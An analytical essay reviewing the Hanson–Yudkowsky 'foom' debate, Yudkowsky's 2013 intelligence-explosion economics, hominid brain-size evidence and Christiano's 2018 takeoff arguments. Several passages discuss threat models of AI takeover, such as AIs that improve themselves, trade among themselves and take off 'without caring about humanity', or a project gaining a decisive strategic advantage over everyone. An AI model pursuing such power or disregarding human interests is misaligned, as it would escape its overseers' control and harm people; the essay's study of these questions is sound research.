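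Hanson thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live off one place. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being much use on its own.

Hanson concluded from this that the ability to rewrite its own design would not necessarily give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky gave an example in November, in *. . . Recursion, Magic*. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program called Eurisko, which could modify its own rules of thumb, and even its rules for modifying rules. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive, in an important sense, than either humans or natural selection. It won a war-game championship, but its improvements stopped leading to enough further improvements. Yudkowsky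 attributed this to a lack of insight, the kind of abstract understanding that lets a person solve a whole class of problems at once. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation. Whoever was right about the cause, Eurisko made limited progress despite having access to its own workings. That fits both Hanson's warning and Yudkowsky's view that a weak AI would achieve nothing by rewriting itself.

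Yudkowsky first responded to the historical test by saying that Hanson had read too much into *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the June post that set out these ideas, and that he had not been thinking of farming when he listed major innovations there. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that the next change to the search would cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones.

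Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer five months later in *Observing Optimization* (21 November), where he argued that population and output are poor measures of how fast a search is progressing. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy each day and hunts 20% better. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be about 9% fewer wolves. Better weapons can also reduce the human population. Yudkowsky would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones after conditions change.

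He also didn't think that biologists could count complexity instead. He used an example from the evolutionary biologist George Williams, the "lowly" liver fluke, whose life cycle is far more elaborate than a frog's. The fluke swims, burrows into a snail, goes through several forms there, waits on a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep. The effect of sex is also hard to predict. It should speed up adaptation, but because it mixes genes across a population, it might also make new species rarer.

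In a second post on the same day, *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky denied ranking innovations the way Hanson had described. He argued that a discovery can have an enormous effect without changing the search process if it opens up many new designs, as animals with specialized cells did. He wrote that the process of evolution didn't change much between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, and that such changes are rare because evolution keeps only what helps within a generation or two. He also had trouble applying his own categories. He called it "a matter of taste" whether the cell counted as a change to the search, and when he discussed DNA he joked that the abstractions were already breaking down.

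Hanson wrote that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, "I sure hope you have some data you can connect them ...". Otherwise, he did not see how anyone could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how much weight he wanted the concepts to bear. Forecasting an exponential and its doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but he wanted to ask only obvious questions, such as whether rabbit fossils should turn up in Precambrian rocks, or whether the curves fall in "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff".

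Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange, although his own test was too weak to refute anything. The dates when fossils first appear are not growth rates. His most important figure here, the one for the human jump, compares the growth of human population with that of animal brains, which are different quantities. Yudkowsky was right that such numbers may be poor evidence about the speed of a search.

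But the defence left his theory with very little historical support. The theory fits almost any record if an innovation's effect can depend on the process, the resources and the number of good designs nearby, and if the categories are partly a matter of taste. The question about soft takeoff is also very different from the question about rabbits, because its answer depends on two quantities, how narrow the range is and where an AI would fall relative to it.

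Yudkowsky had made a claim of this kind in a comment on Hanson's post *AI Go Foom*. (The book dates the post 10 November, which must be a mistake, since the post quotes another from 18 November.) Hanson had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument as saying that a machine can alter more of itself than a person can, so it can improve faster, and whatever improves faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky replied with his own version of the thesis. If any reasonable set of curves that fits the history of optimization so far is applied to an AI that puts its output into improving itself, the result is either flat or a foom. This argument depends on fitting curves to history, which he later described as very difficult.

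### Engelbart and the imaginary company

Hanson had opened the November debate with the other half of the dispute, whether one project could leave the rest behind. *Fund UberTool?* (12 November) describes an imaginary company that improves the tools it uses to make tools. The company keeps the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

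Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to it in real life. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most people had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve each other and what they would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time and seen modern software, because good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

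Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (26 November), he argued that Engelbart's tools left the hard part of the work to human brains. Cutting and pasting saves a writer some labour but does not supply better arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes a real gain of 2%. He added that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

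This is the feedback that dies out, because each gain makes possible only a smaller one. Yudkowsky compared it to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If the compiler is run on its own code and becomes 20% faster, it can then do more optimizing in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never above 25%. He argued that an AI would differ if it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world had been doing.

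Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the gains that feed into further gains count. His percentages were illustrations, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence for either side, because Hanson would expect it of any small team and Yudkowsky would expect it of any team whose tools cannot think. The exchange did produce a condition that people can look for, which is that a project can pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if it does most of the work that drives its own improvement. Yudkowsky granted that no person, company or country had turned an early advantage in computers into lasting dominance.

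Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more than their tone suggests about what lets one competitor get far ahead of the others. On 16 November, Hanson had listed factors that affect the size of this gap. It is larger if past wins help a competitor to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if information leaks, or if competitors share standards and need one another's products. After Hanson corrected one sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own. These included how differently the competitors are built and what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought those two factors, together with the accumulated advantage from past wins, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he was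 not convinced that AIs would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

### Who can copy an innovation?

*Surprised by Brains* (23 November), a dialogue set before humans had achieved much, introduced chimpanzees into the argument. Yudkowsky's sceptic sees no reason why hominids should outpace their near relatives. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominid genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and that by the law of comparative advantage, hominids should benefit from trading with them even if chimpanzees are worse at everything.

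Hanson answered with his earlier point about information sharing. Useful genes rarely pass between species, so a better brain could spread only as its owners multiplied, whereas people can imitate one another. He said the important question was what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading through imitation.

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI's gains would come mainly from rewriting the machinery of its own thinking. Even if several AIs traded such improvements, he said, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Hanson replied that this was the key point and that Yudkowsky had yet to argue for it. He asked why one AI's innovation would not soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would use it for war when it could trade.

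Hanson meant the barrier between AI projects, while Yudkowsky meant the one between AIs and people. Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason to think that humans could fall behind machines in general, as chimpanzees fell behind humans, but no reason to expect one machine to beat the rest.

Yudkowsky partly separated the two points on 27 November, in a comment on his post *Total Nano Domination*. He wrote that several AI projects might develop in step, trade with each other, reach a compromise and take off together, without caring about humanity at all. So the danger he feared did not require a single winner, though he still thought one was likely. He argued briefly that different AI designs had little in common, so an improvement to one might not fit another, and that a large role for insights would widen the gaps between projects. He called this a quick preview, and Hanson's question about copying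 between AIs needed a fuller answer.

The guest blogger Carl Shulman pressed the point using Hanson's own scenario. Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before hand-coded AI, and he could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He added that a project could copy a few loyal experts millions of times, and the copies would all begin with exactly the same aims. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets were impossible to keep, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. He also doubted that copies would cooperate so well, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

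A year's lead matters more the faster the economy grows. If an economy doubles every month, as in the slower version of Hanson's forecast, a year is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Hanson's scenario avoids so large a lead because the first emulations are too expensive to be of much use, which gives rivals time to catch up before rapid growth begins. Yudkowsky described a case in which emulated researchers run at ten thousand times human speed. They do nearly a year's work in 50 minutes, so a rival who copies the idea an hour later may be too late. He used this scenario, which he did not believe as a forecast, to argue that races become less stable once a project contains its own factories and researchers, though he allowed that such a world might still be stable.

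The history of imitation supports Hanson's argument only if copying keeps pace with improvement. By his account, farmers and industrialists copied each other well enough to keep the leaders' advantage far smaller than the one humans gained over other animals. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence on whether AI developers would copy each other that well.

### The concessions and the odds

The main concessions in the June and November posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected are these:

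| Who | What he granted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A "1/4–1/2 probability" that the series of growth modes would not continue much as before | Comment on *The Weak Inside View*, 18 November |
| Hanson | "Long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, but not strongly so" | *Setting the Stage*, 18 November |
| Hanson | "Meta innovations may well be on average bigger than the average innovation" | Comment on *Life's Story Continues*, 21 November |
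| Yudkowsky | His analogies "are at best good for qualitative predictions" | *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, 23 June |
| Yudkowsky | His view is "only strong enough to produce loose, qualitative conclusions" | *The Weak Inside View*, 18 November |
| Yudkowsky | "I will concede that farming was a watershed invention" | *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .*, 24 November |
| Yudkowsky | "Robin and Jon have answered my challenge and I retract my words" | Comment on the same post |

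(The dates are those of the posts, and the comments may be slightly later.)

Yudkowsky conceded less about farming than his remark suggests. Twelve days earlier he had written that farming "sets too low a standard" for a list of great innovations. He now called it a watershed, but for a different reason from Hanson's. He argued that farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and so to writing, and that its surpluses let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. Hanson replied that by "farming" he meant whatever had caused growth to jump at that time, but he still found it implausible that writing was the main cause. He thought specialization was a more promising candidate, but found it hard to see that as the main cause either.

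Yudkowsky's retraction concerned his claim that economists treat better technology mostly as something that arrives from outside their models. He had invited correction, and Hanson and a reader called Jon pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which models technical progress as a product of the economy itself. After that he could no longer say that economists had ignored where discoveries come from, though he could still say that the researchers in their models were all human.

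Hanson's first concession is his most revealing. Yudkowsky had asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes just stopped. Hanson answered that it would be "only one or two bits of surprise", which means a probability of one in two or one in four. Yet in *Setting the Stage* he put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1%. Together, these figures imply that even if the series stopped, such a takeover would have less than a one in twenty-five chance. The growth record cannot explain odds that low, because they apply even if the record has failed as a guide. They must rest mostly on Hanson's other beliefs that innovations leak, that progress comes from many small insights and that emulations would probably come first.

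Yudkowsky's estimate is less certain. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". In his comment on the post, Yudkowsky credited I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but neither confirmed nor corrected the number. "Over 10%" also has no upper limit, so the gap between the two estimates may have been much wider than tenfold.

Hanson's figure covered only hand-coded AI. On 24 November, Shulman asked him to also estimate the chance that a secret government project with a six-month lead in emulations would make itself the single power in charge of the world, if it used the methods of control that Hanson had discussed. Hanson gave no number and replied that Shulman would first have to convince people of his model of how such a regime arises.

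## Can hominid evolution measure the returns on intelligence?

By the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had conceded that his analogies supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. But he had also argued, from the dates of human evolution, that roughly constant selection pressure produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he tried to turn this into evidence about how much extra cognitive ability a given extra investment produces, whether that investment is selection, brain tissue, computing power or research.

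The shape of the curve determines whether recursive self-improvement dies out or takes off. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of work, so that each tenfold increase in work adds the same amount of ability. A million units of work then produce six units of ability, and adding those six to the next round's work raises ability only to 6.000003. Yudkowsky calls this a fizzle. If returns are just high enough to sustain themselves, the result is "combustion", steady exponential growth like that of the world economy. An explosion needs returns that are well above that level and arrive quickly.

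He illustrates why timing matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction rate doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had produced the same multiplier, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

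### The evidence from time, brains and genes

Yudkowsky counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each step had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years. He calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", since the three names mark fairly arbitrary points in the fossil record. He also appeals to broader evidence, including throats shaped for speech, tools, campfires and brain size. Progress looks to him linear or moderately faster than linear.

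Yudkowsky bases his argument from brain size on energy use. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success whether it goes to the brain or, say, the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, and more thinking had little further value, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky compares this to people spending more on lighting after bulbs become more efficient. He infers that better brain design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that extra thinking still increased reproductive success.

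Hominid evolution refutes the idea that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because the step from *Australopithecus* to humans did not require a brain a hundred times larger. But Yudkowsky admits that it shows very little about how much a larger brain of the same design would achieve.

He draws a further limit from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. For an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time is nearly 7,700 generations, or about 190,000 years at 25 years per generation. If each improvement to the brain had given a much smaller advantage than the last,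 brain evolution would have almost stopped.

Yudkowsky's lower bound therefore implies only that the cognitive returns to selection did not fall sharply between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. It bears on AI only if several other things are true. Selection for intelligence must not have risen enough to hide a fall in returns, and the fossil measures must track ability. Returns must also fall no faster for engineers than they did for evolution, and they must not start falling faster just past the human level. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason why they would start falling faster there.

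### What linear returns would imply

Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside. Yudkowsky asks what happens if a mind does the work of improving itself, which he calls folding the curve in. The outcome depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve relating work to ability, as a simple model shows. Let W be the total work done so far, and let ability be W^p. Selection adds to W at a steady rate, whereas a self-improving mind adds to W at a rate proportional to its ability.

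| Returns | Ability under steady selection | Ability when the mind does the work |
|---|---|---|
| p = ½ | Rises ever more slowly | Rises by equal amounts |
| p = 1 | Rises by equal amounts | Rises exponentially |
| p = 2 | Rises ever faster | Becomes infinite on a finite date |

So "linear or moderately faster than linear" covers two very different futures. Growth is exponential if p = 1, as it is under combustion, and faster than exponential if p is even slightly above 1. In the exponential case, the doubling time depends on how much selection an hour of engineering is worth, which can't be learned from fossils.

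Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to improve explosively, with few cases in between. The exponential version of the model has no such divide, because a weak mind improves by the same percentage each year as a strong one. His prediction therefore requires either returns above linear or a separate reason why weak systems get stuck. He says he is very uncertain about the minimum an AI would need to get started.

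### Was selection for intelligence constant?

Selection pressure on hominid brains almost certainly was not constant, as Yudkowsky says in the 2013 report. Scorpions might compete on armour, but contests between hominids increasingly depended on who had the better brain, so brains came under more selection per million years than before. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that this pressure rose a thousandfold, in which case the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken as much selection on brains as everything since the first multicellular life.

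A far smaller rise in selection for intelligence would overturn the argument from dates. If selection was on average eighteen times stronger in the last 1.8 million years than in the 3.2 million before, the second step took about ten times as much evolution as the first. Yudkowsky does not estimate the actual rise, though he allows that it may have been large.

He has two replies. First, strong selection cannot build complex machinery much faster, because a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene cannot spread until the other is common, so many of the steps have to happen one after another. He thinks this explains why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Second, he uses the genetic floor to argue that a great deal of selection and sharply weaker mutations could not have produced only a small gap between chimpanzees and humans, because weak mutations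 would hardly have spread. If selection was very strong, he argues, humans must be vastly smarter than chimpanzees, and the returns were probably about linear.

The weakness of the second reply is that the floor is measured in offspring, and Yudkowsky needs one measured in ability. He accepts that the two can come apart through sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. A tiny cognitive gain then earns a large reproductive prize, which an AI working on protein folding would not get. The same could happen in any contest where it pays to be a little cleverer than the neighbours. (The essays of 2018 pressed a broader objection, that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness.)

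Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had been falling, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple form of language while hominids were evolving complex grammar. By contrast, he notes, millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by having far better poison. But chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection was pushing them in the same direction about as hard as it pushed hominids. Yudkowsky's own account of hominid competition gives a reason to think the pressure on chimpanzees was weaker or different.

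### Did hominin brains grew gradually or in jumps?

The fossil record has improved since 2013. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) compiled 285 skull capacities and 431 body mass estimates. The fossils cover about seven million years of hominins, the human line since its split from chimpanzees. Experts disagree about the dates, species labels and family tree, so the team ran each model 1,000 times, using 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 sampled trees.

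Their method separates growth within a species from differences between species, while allowing for body size. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species over time. The arrival of new species did not predict larger relative brain size, and after accounting for body mass there was no separate trend from earlier species to later ones. This contradicts the view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. The growth also accelerated, with a shallow trend in *Australopithecus africanus*, a steeper one in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and the steepest in Neanderthals.

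Their results support Yudkowsky's description of the curve as linear or somewhat faster. But Püschel and colleagues argue against a single constant pressure, and suggest that selection for larger brains differed in strength between species and periods. They note that the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. The growth could therefore have sped up because selection got stronger, while the return on each unit of selection stayed level or fell, and skull measurements cannot distinguish this from rising returns.

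The study had no matching estimate of body mass for 184 of its 285 skulls, so the researchers drew one at random from the range for the species, using age and region as well where they had enough specimens. The results did not change substantially when they tested many alternative assumptions, including different species labels and other ways of filling in missing body masses.

*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, an earlier analysis, also finds a mainly gradual increase. It attributes 64% or 88% of the trend to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* species and the disappearance of smaller-brained relatives. The two analyses differ on how much species turnover mattered, but neither attributes most of the growth to sudden jumps between species.

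Body size accounts for part of the increase in absolute brain volume. *Competing models of hominin body size evolution* (Gardner, Püschel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 386 specimens from 21 groups and found strong evidence for a marked rise in body mass in later *Homo*. Since larger-bodied hominin species also had larger brains, the fourfold figure probably overstates the growth in brain tissue used for thinking.

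### Does brain volume track ability?

Brain volume is an investment, and Yudkowsky needs to know the return. He recognises that inferring it from brain size takes a long chain of reasoning. A larger brain implies that the extra tissue's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, which suggests better algorithms, which in turn suggest greater ability. He argues that if size alone had been enough, humans would have evolved from *Australopithecus* much faster, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly.

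Comparisons among living people do not help much. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so brain size accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ. Childhood nutrition or disease could explain some of that correlation. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than other scientists, but his brain was not twice the normal size.

A further difficulty is that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and human heads do not seem to be at the limit that childbirth sets. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. In a footnote, he considers whether more efficient brains have recently led to smaller ones. If so, either extra thinking now adds much less to reproductive success, or extra tissue now adds much less to thinking. The second would be the kind of diminishing return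 he set out to exclude, but it would apply only to larger brains, and he expects better algorithms to matter more.

### Does the bound carry over to engineers?

Engineers can build things that evolution almost never produces. A freely rotating wheel is efficient, but it has appeared only a handful of times in biology because it is hard to reach through a series of small changes that are each useful. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty curve for engineers should lie below evolution's, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

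Engineers could be faster than evolution at every stage and still divide their time between the stages differently. Yudkowsky imagines that they take eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. Both steps would be far quicker than evolution's, but the second would take longer than the first, whereas fossil dates suggest that it was a short final step in evolution. He admits that this is possible but says it would astonish him, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have nearly everything needed to build a human.

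That reply assumes that engineers build something like a hominid brain. Yudkowsky says that if the eighty-and-ninety-year history happened, he would conclude that engineers had found a way to match *Homo erectus* without building anything like it. He points out that chess programs had already beaten people with methods that were quite unlike human ones and did not carry over to other tasks. For systems of that kind, the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to which ones engineers will find hard.

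The evidence may also be biased, because only planets that produced intelligence have anyone to look at the record. Yudkowsky illustrates this with many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another, so their times don't show which locks were hardest. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, he argues that such a hidden obstacle would take up a large part of the planet's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one, so this bias affects the hominid argument much less than it affects claims about how easily evolution could produce a mouse.

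### Chimpanzees at Jane Street

The same comparison had been central to Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate at Jane Street Capital in June 2011. They debated whether those who start an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. In the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, they disagree about whether a mind is powerful because of its architecture (its basic design) or its content (the facts and routines it contains).

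Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the people in it and what they do. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, and skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a stick, but don't do better than people in any science. He drew the history of hominid intelligence in the air as a flat line, a sharp rise and another flat line. The fossils show no such step in brain size, so the sharp rise would have to be in what brains could do.

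Hanson granted that some change had let humans outcompete every other species, and he thought it was probably the ability to share culture. He asked how many more changes of that kind remained, and argued that there would have to be a lot of them for one machine in a basement to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

Hanson also suggested that chimpanzees lack social skills more than intelligence, and that people could use them for many jobs if the chimps were willing to take orders. Yudkowsky asked, "Why can't we raise chimps to be scientists?" Hanson replied that many laboratory jobs do not need much intelligence, which did not answer the question about doing science. Yudkowsky's example shows that a chimpanzee brain is not enough for science, but it does not show how much more a better-than-human design could do than a human brain.

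Hanson's largest concession was to describe a case that fitted Yudkowsky's fears. A brain emulation is useless until it is accurate enough, and then it works as well as a person. If computing is already cheap when someone reaches that accuracy, the first project could quickly make large numbers of copies. Hanson thought, as he had in 2008, that computing would more likely still be expensive. Yudkowsky compared the first successful AI project to chimpanzees crossing a threshold and becoming human, then added, "Yes, I know that's not evolutionarily accurate". He also acknowledged that he was reasoning from a single sample, as he thought nearly everyone in the argument was.

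Near the end, Hanson said the main disagreement was about how local the change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become. Even a perfect measurement of the returns on intelligence in hominid evolution would not settle that disagreement.

By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

### "Reference class tennis"

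By 2013, Yudkowsky was complaining that such arguments were "reference class tennis", in which each person compares AI to a favourite set of past cases and refuses to consider others. In remarks that Hanson later quoted, he noted that Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, Ray Kurzweil compared it to technologies that follow Moore's law, and someone else compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky argued that people can test conflicting causal models against evidence, which they can't do with conflicting reference classes.

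Yudkowsky connected his alternative with a criticism the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but the pattern depended on employers' and workers' expectations, and it shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to extending Moore's law had the same form. He proposed that each side write down its causes as explicit curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. One test was that no acceptable model should imply that ten chimpanzees could replace a human thinker. From this he argued that Hanson's forecasts, which mainly counted extra copies of human-level minds, were biased downwards. In a comment on a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but still saw a bias in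 this case.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson regarded the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as "a useful if weak data-driven prior". He denied having "one true analogy" or believing in a hidden law that growth must follow. He otherwise repeated his earlier arguments that such speed-ups in growth are so rare that one more factor is unlikely to cause another, and that concepts economists have tested are safer than new ones.

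Hanson granted that the ability of AIs to change their own designs "would be a new factor in the world", and that it could affect how well they improve themselves. He would also make an exception to his prior given good reason to think this factor unusually likely to speed up growth. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to supply such a reason. He repeated his 2008 concession that his predictions were only qualitative, and added that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. His complaint about reference classes also applies in part to his own evidence, since the hominid record is a class with one member. The hominid argument is better than a bare analogy because people can check its premises, but the premise of constant selection has not held up well.

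## What did the 2018 essays make of chimpanzees and economic growth?

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a slow takeoff. Its answer to the hominid analogy is based on the fact that selection on hominid brains, however strong, favoured leaving descendants, whereas nobody builds AI for that purpose. Christiano published the essay on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. A day earlier, the research group AI Impacts had published a page that took a similar view of the chimpanzee case, after asking how often technologies of any kind make sudden jumps.

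### Christiano's test

Christiano thought the main disagreement was about what happens before anyone has a superintelligent AI. In the fast takeoff he described, weaker systems matter little by comparison, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected AI that was merely very powerful to come first and push growth to perhaps 50% a year. AI that could double the economy in a year would follow some years later. On this view, AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

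Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one, and so on.

The test rules out more than a few growth paths only if "before" means that the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. If the four-year doubling only has to end before the one-year doubling ends, almost any path passes, because a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubled, unless output fell earlier in that period.

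AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies this stricter reading to the past, using output estimates that come mostly from DeLong's series, the one Hanson had used. For every doubling in n years, the researchers checked whether output had already doubled in 4n years or less. They found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
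- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. Output had been growing so slowly that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

By Christiano's standard, scaled up to longer periods, the arrival of farming was a fast takeoff and the arrival of industry was not. In Hanson's fit, too, farming, unlike industry, took over abruptly. This is weak confirmation, because both results depend on the same poor figures for early output.

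### Why a slightly worse AI should matter

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short version of his case first written for Facebook, Christiano argues that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would have almost as big an impact as a good one. He thought this kind of argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

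Few people would dispute the first step, because a worse version of almost any machine comes before the good one, even if only shortly before. The hominid analogy applies to the second step. If the slightly worse AGI compares to the finished one as a chimpanzee does to a human, it will be nearly useless, and the first good AGI will arrive in a world that AI has hardly changed. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff.

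### The answer to the hominid analogy

His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present surroundings. For a chimpanzee, this has little to do with designing technology, doing science or building up shared knowledge.
2. When nothing selects for an ability, simple changes that would greatly improve it can remain unused for a very long time.
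3. Such an ability can then rise abruptly, either as a side effect of selection for something else or because new conditions make it pay. Christiano thought that features of human technology also change quickly when nobody is trying to improve them.
4. The sudden human leap in usefulness can therefore happen even if intelligence is an ordinary sort of thing to engineer.
5. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they will find the simple improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise much more steadily.

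Christiano wrote that chimpanzee life and science must overlap somewhat, because otherwise evolution would never have produced humans.

One objection to the first point is that humans have taken over the world, which has surely been good for their fitness, so in a sense evolution was selecting for usefulness all along. Christiano replied that evolution cannot select for a skill because it will help an animal's distant descendants. He also argued that intelligence helps groups far more than individuals, and that selection acts mostly on individuals. An early human who taught the neighbours' children a better way to make fire, for example, would have gained very little from it.

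He concluded that an AI system at the chimpanzee's level of development, but built to be useful, would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought releasing one into the world of 2018 would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

The claims about evolution are plausible and explain how a leap could occur. They do less to show that a leap was likely, or that it would not have happened if evolution had been selecting for science from the start. Ngo (2020) questioned this last point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The answer depends heavily on how humans came to accumulate culture.

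Christiano's argument about developers works better for the AI industry as a whole than for a single training run. A company wants a useful product, but a training run usually optimizes something narrower, such as predicting the next word in a text, and a useful ability may appear as a by-product. Firms that notice a valuable ability will then try to improve and sell it. But they cannot pursue an improvement before somebody has thought of it, so trying to build useful systems does not guarantee that usefulness will rise smoothly.

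### How far should the human leap move anyone?

In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano conceded that the difference between chimpanzees and humans "stands in stark contrast to the normal pattern of human technological development". He accepted that one might infer from this that intelligence is very unlike other technologies, but he thought a much simpler explanation was that evolution selects for different things than engineers aim at.

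He added that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human leap.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either intelligence is "lumpy", so that a small improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in usefulness even when builders are aiming for usefulness, or it is ordinary. Bayes' rule says that the evidence changes the odds between them according to how strongly each one predicted it. The lumpy view can predict the human leap with a probability of at most 1. The ordinary view also predicts it whenever Christiano's explanation is correct, so it gives the leap a probability of at least p, where p is the prior probability of that explanation. Therefore

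odds after seeing the leap ≤ (odds before) × 1/p

In an invented example, someone starts with a 10% chance that intelligence is lumpy, which is odds of 1 to 9. If p is one half, the leap can at most double those odds, which raises the chance to about 18%. If p is one tenth, the leap can raise the odds up to tenfold, which brings the chance to about 53%.

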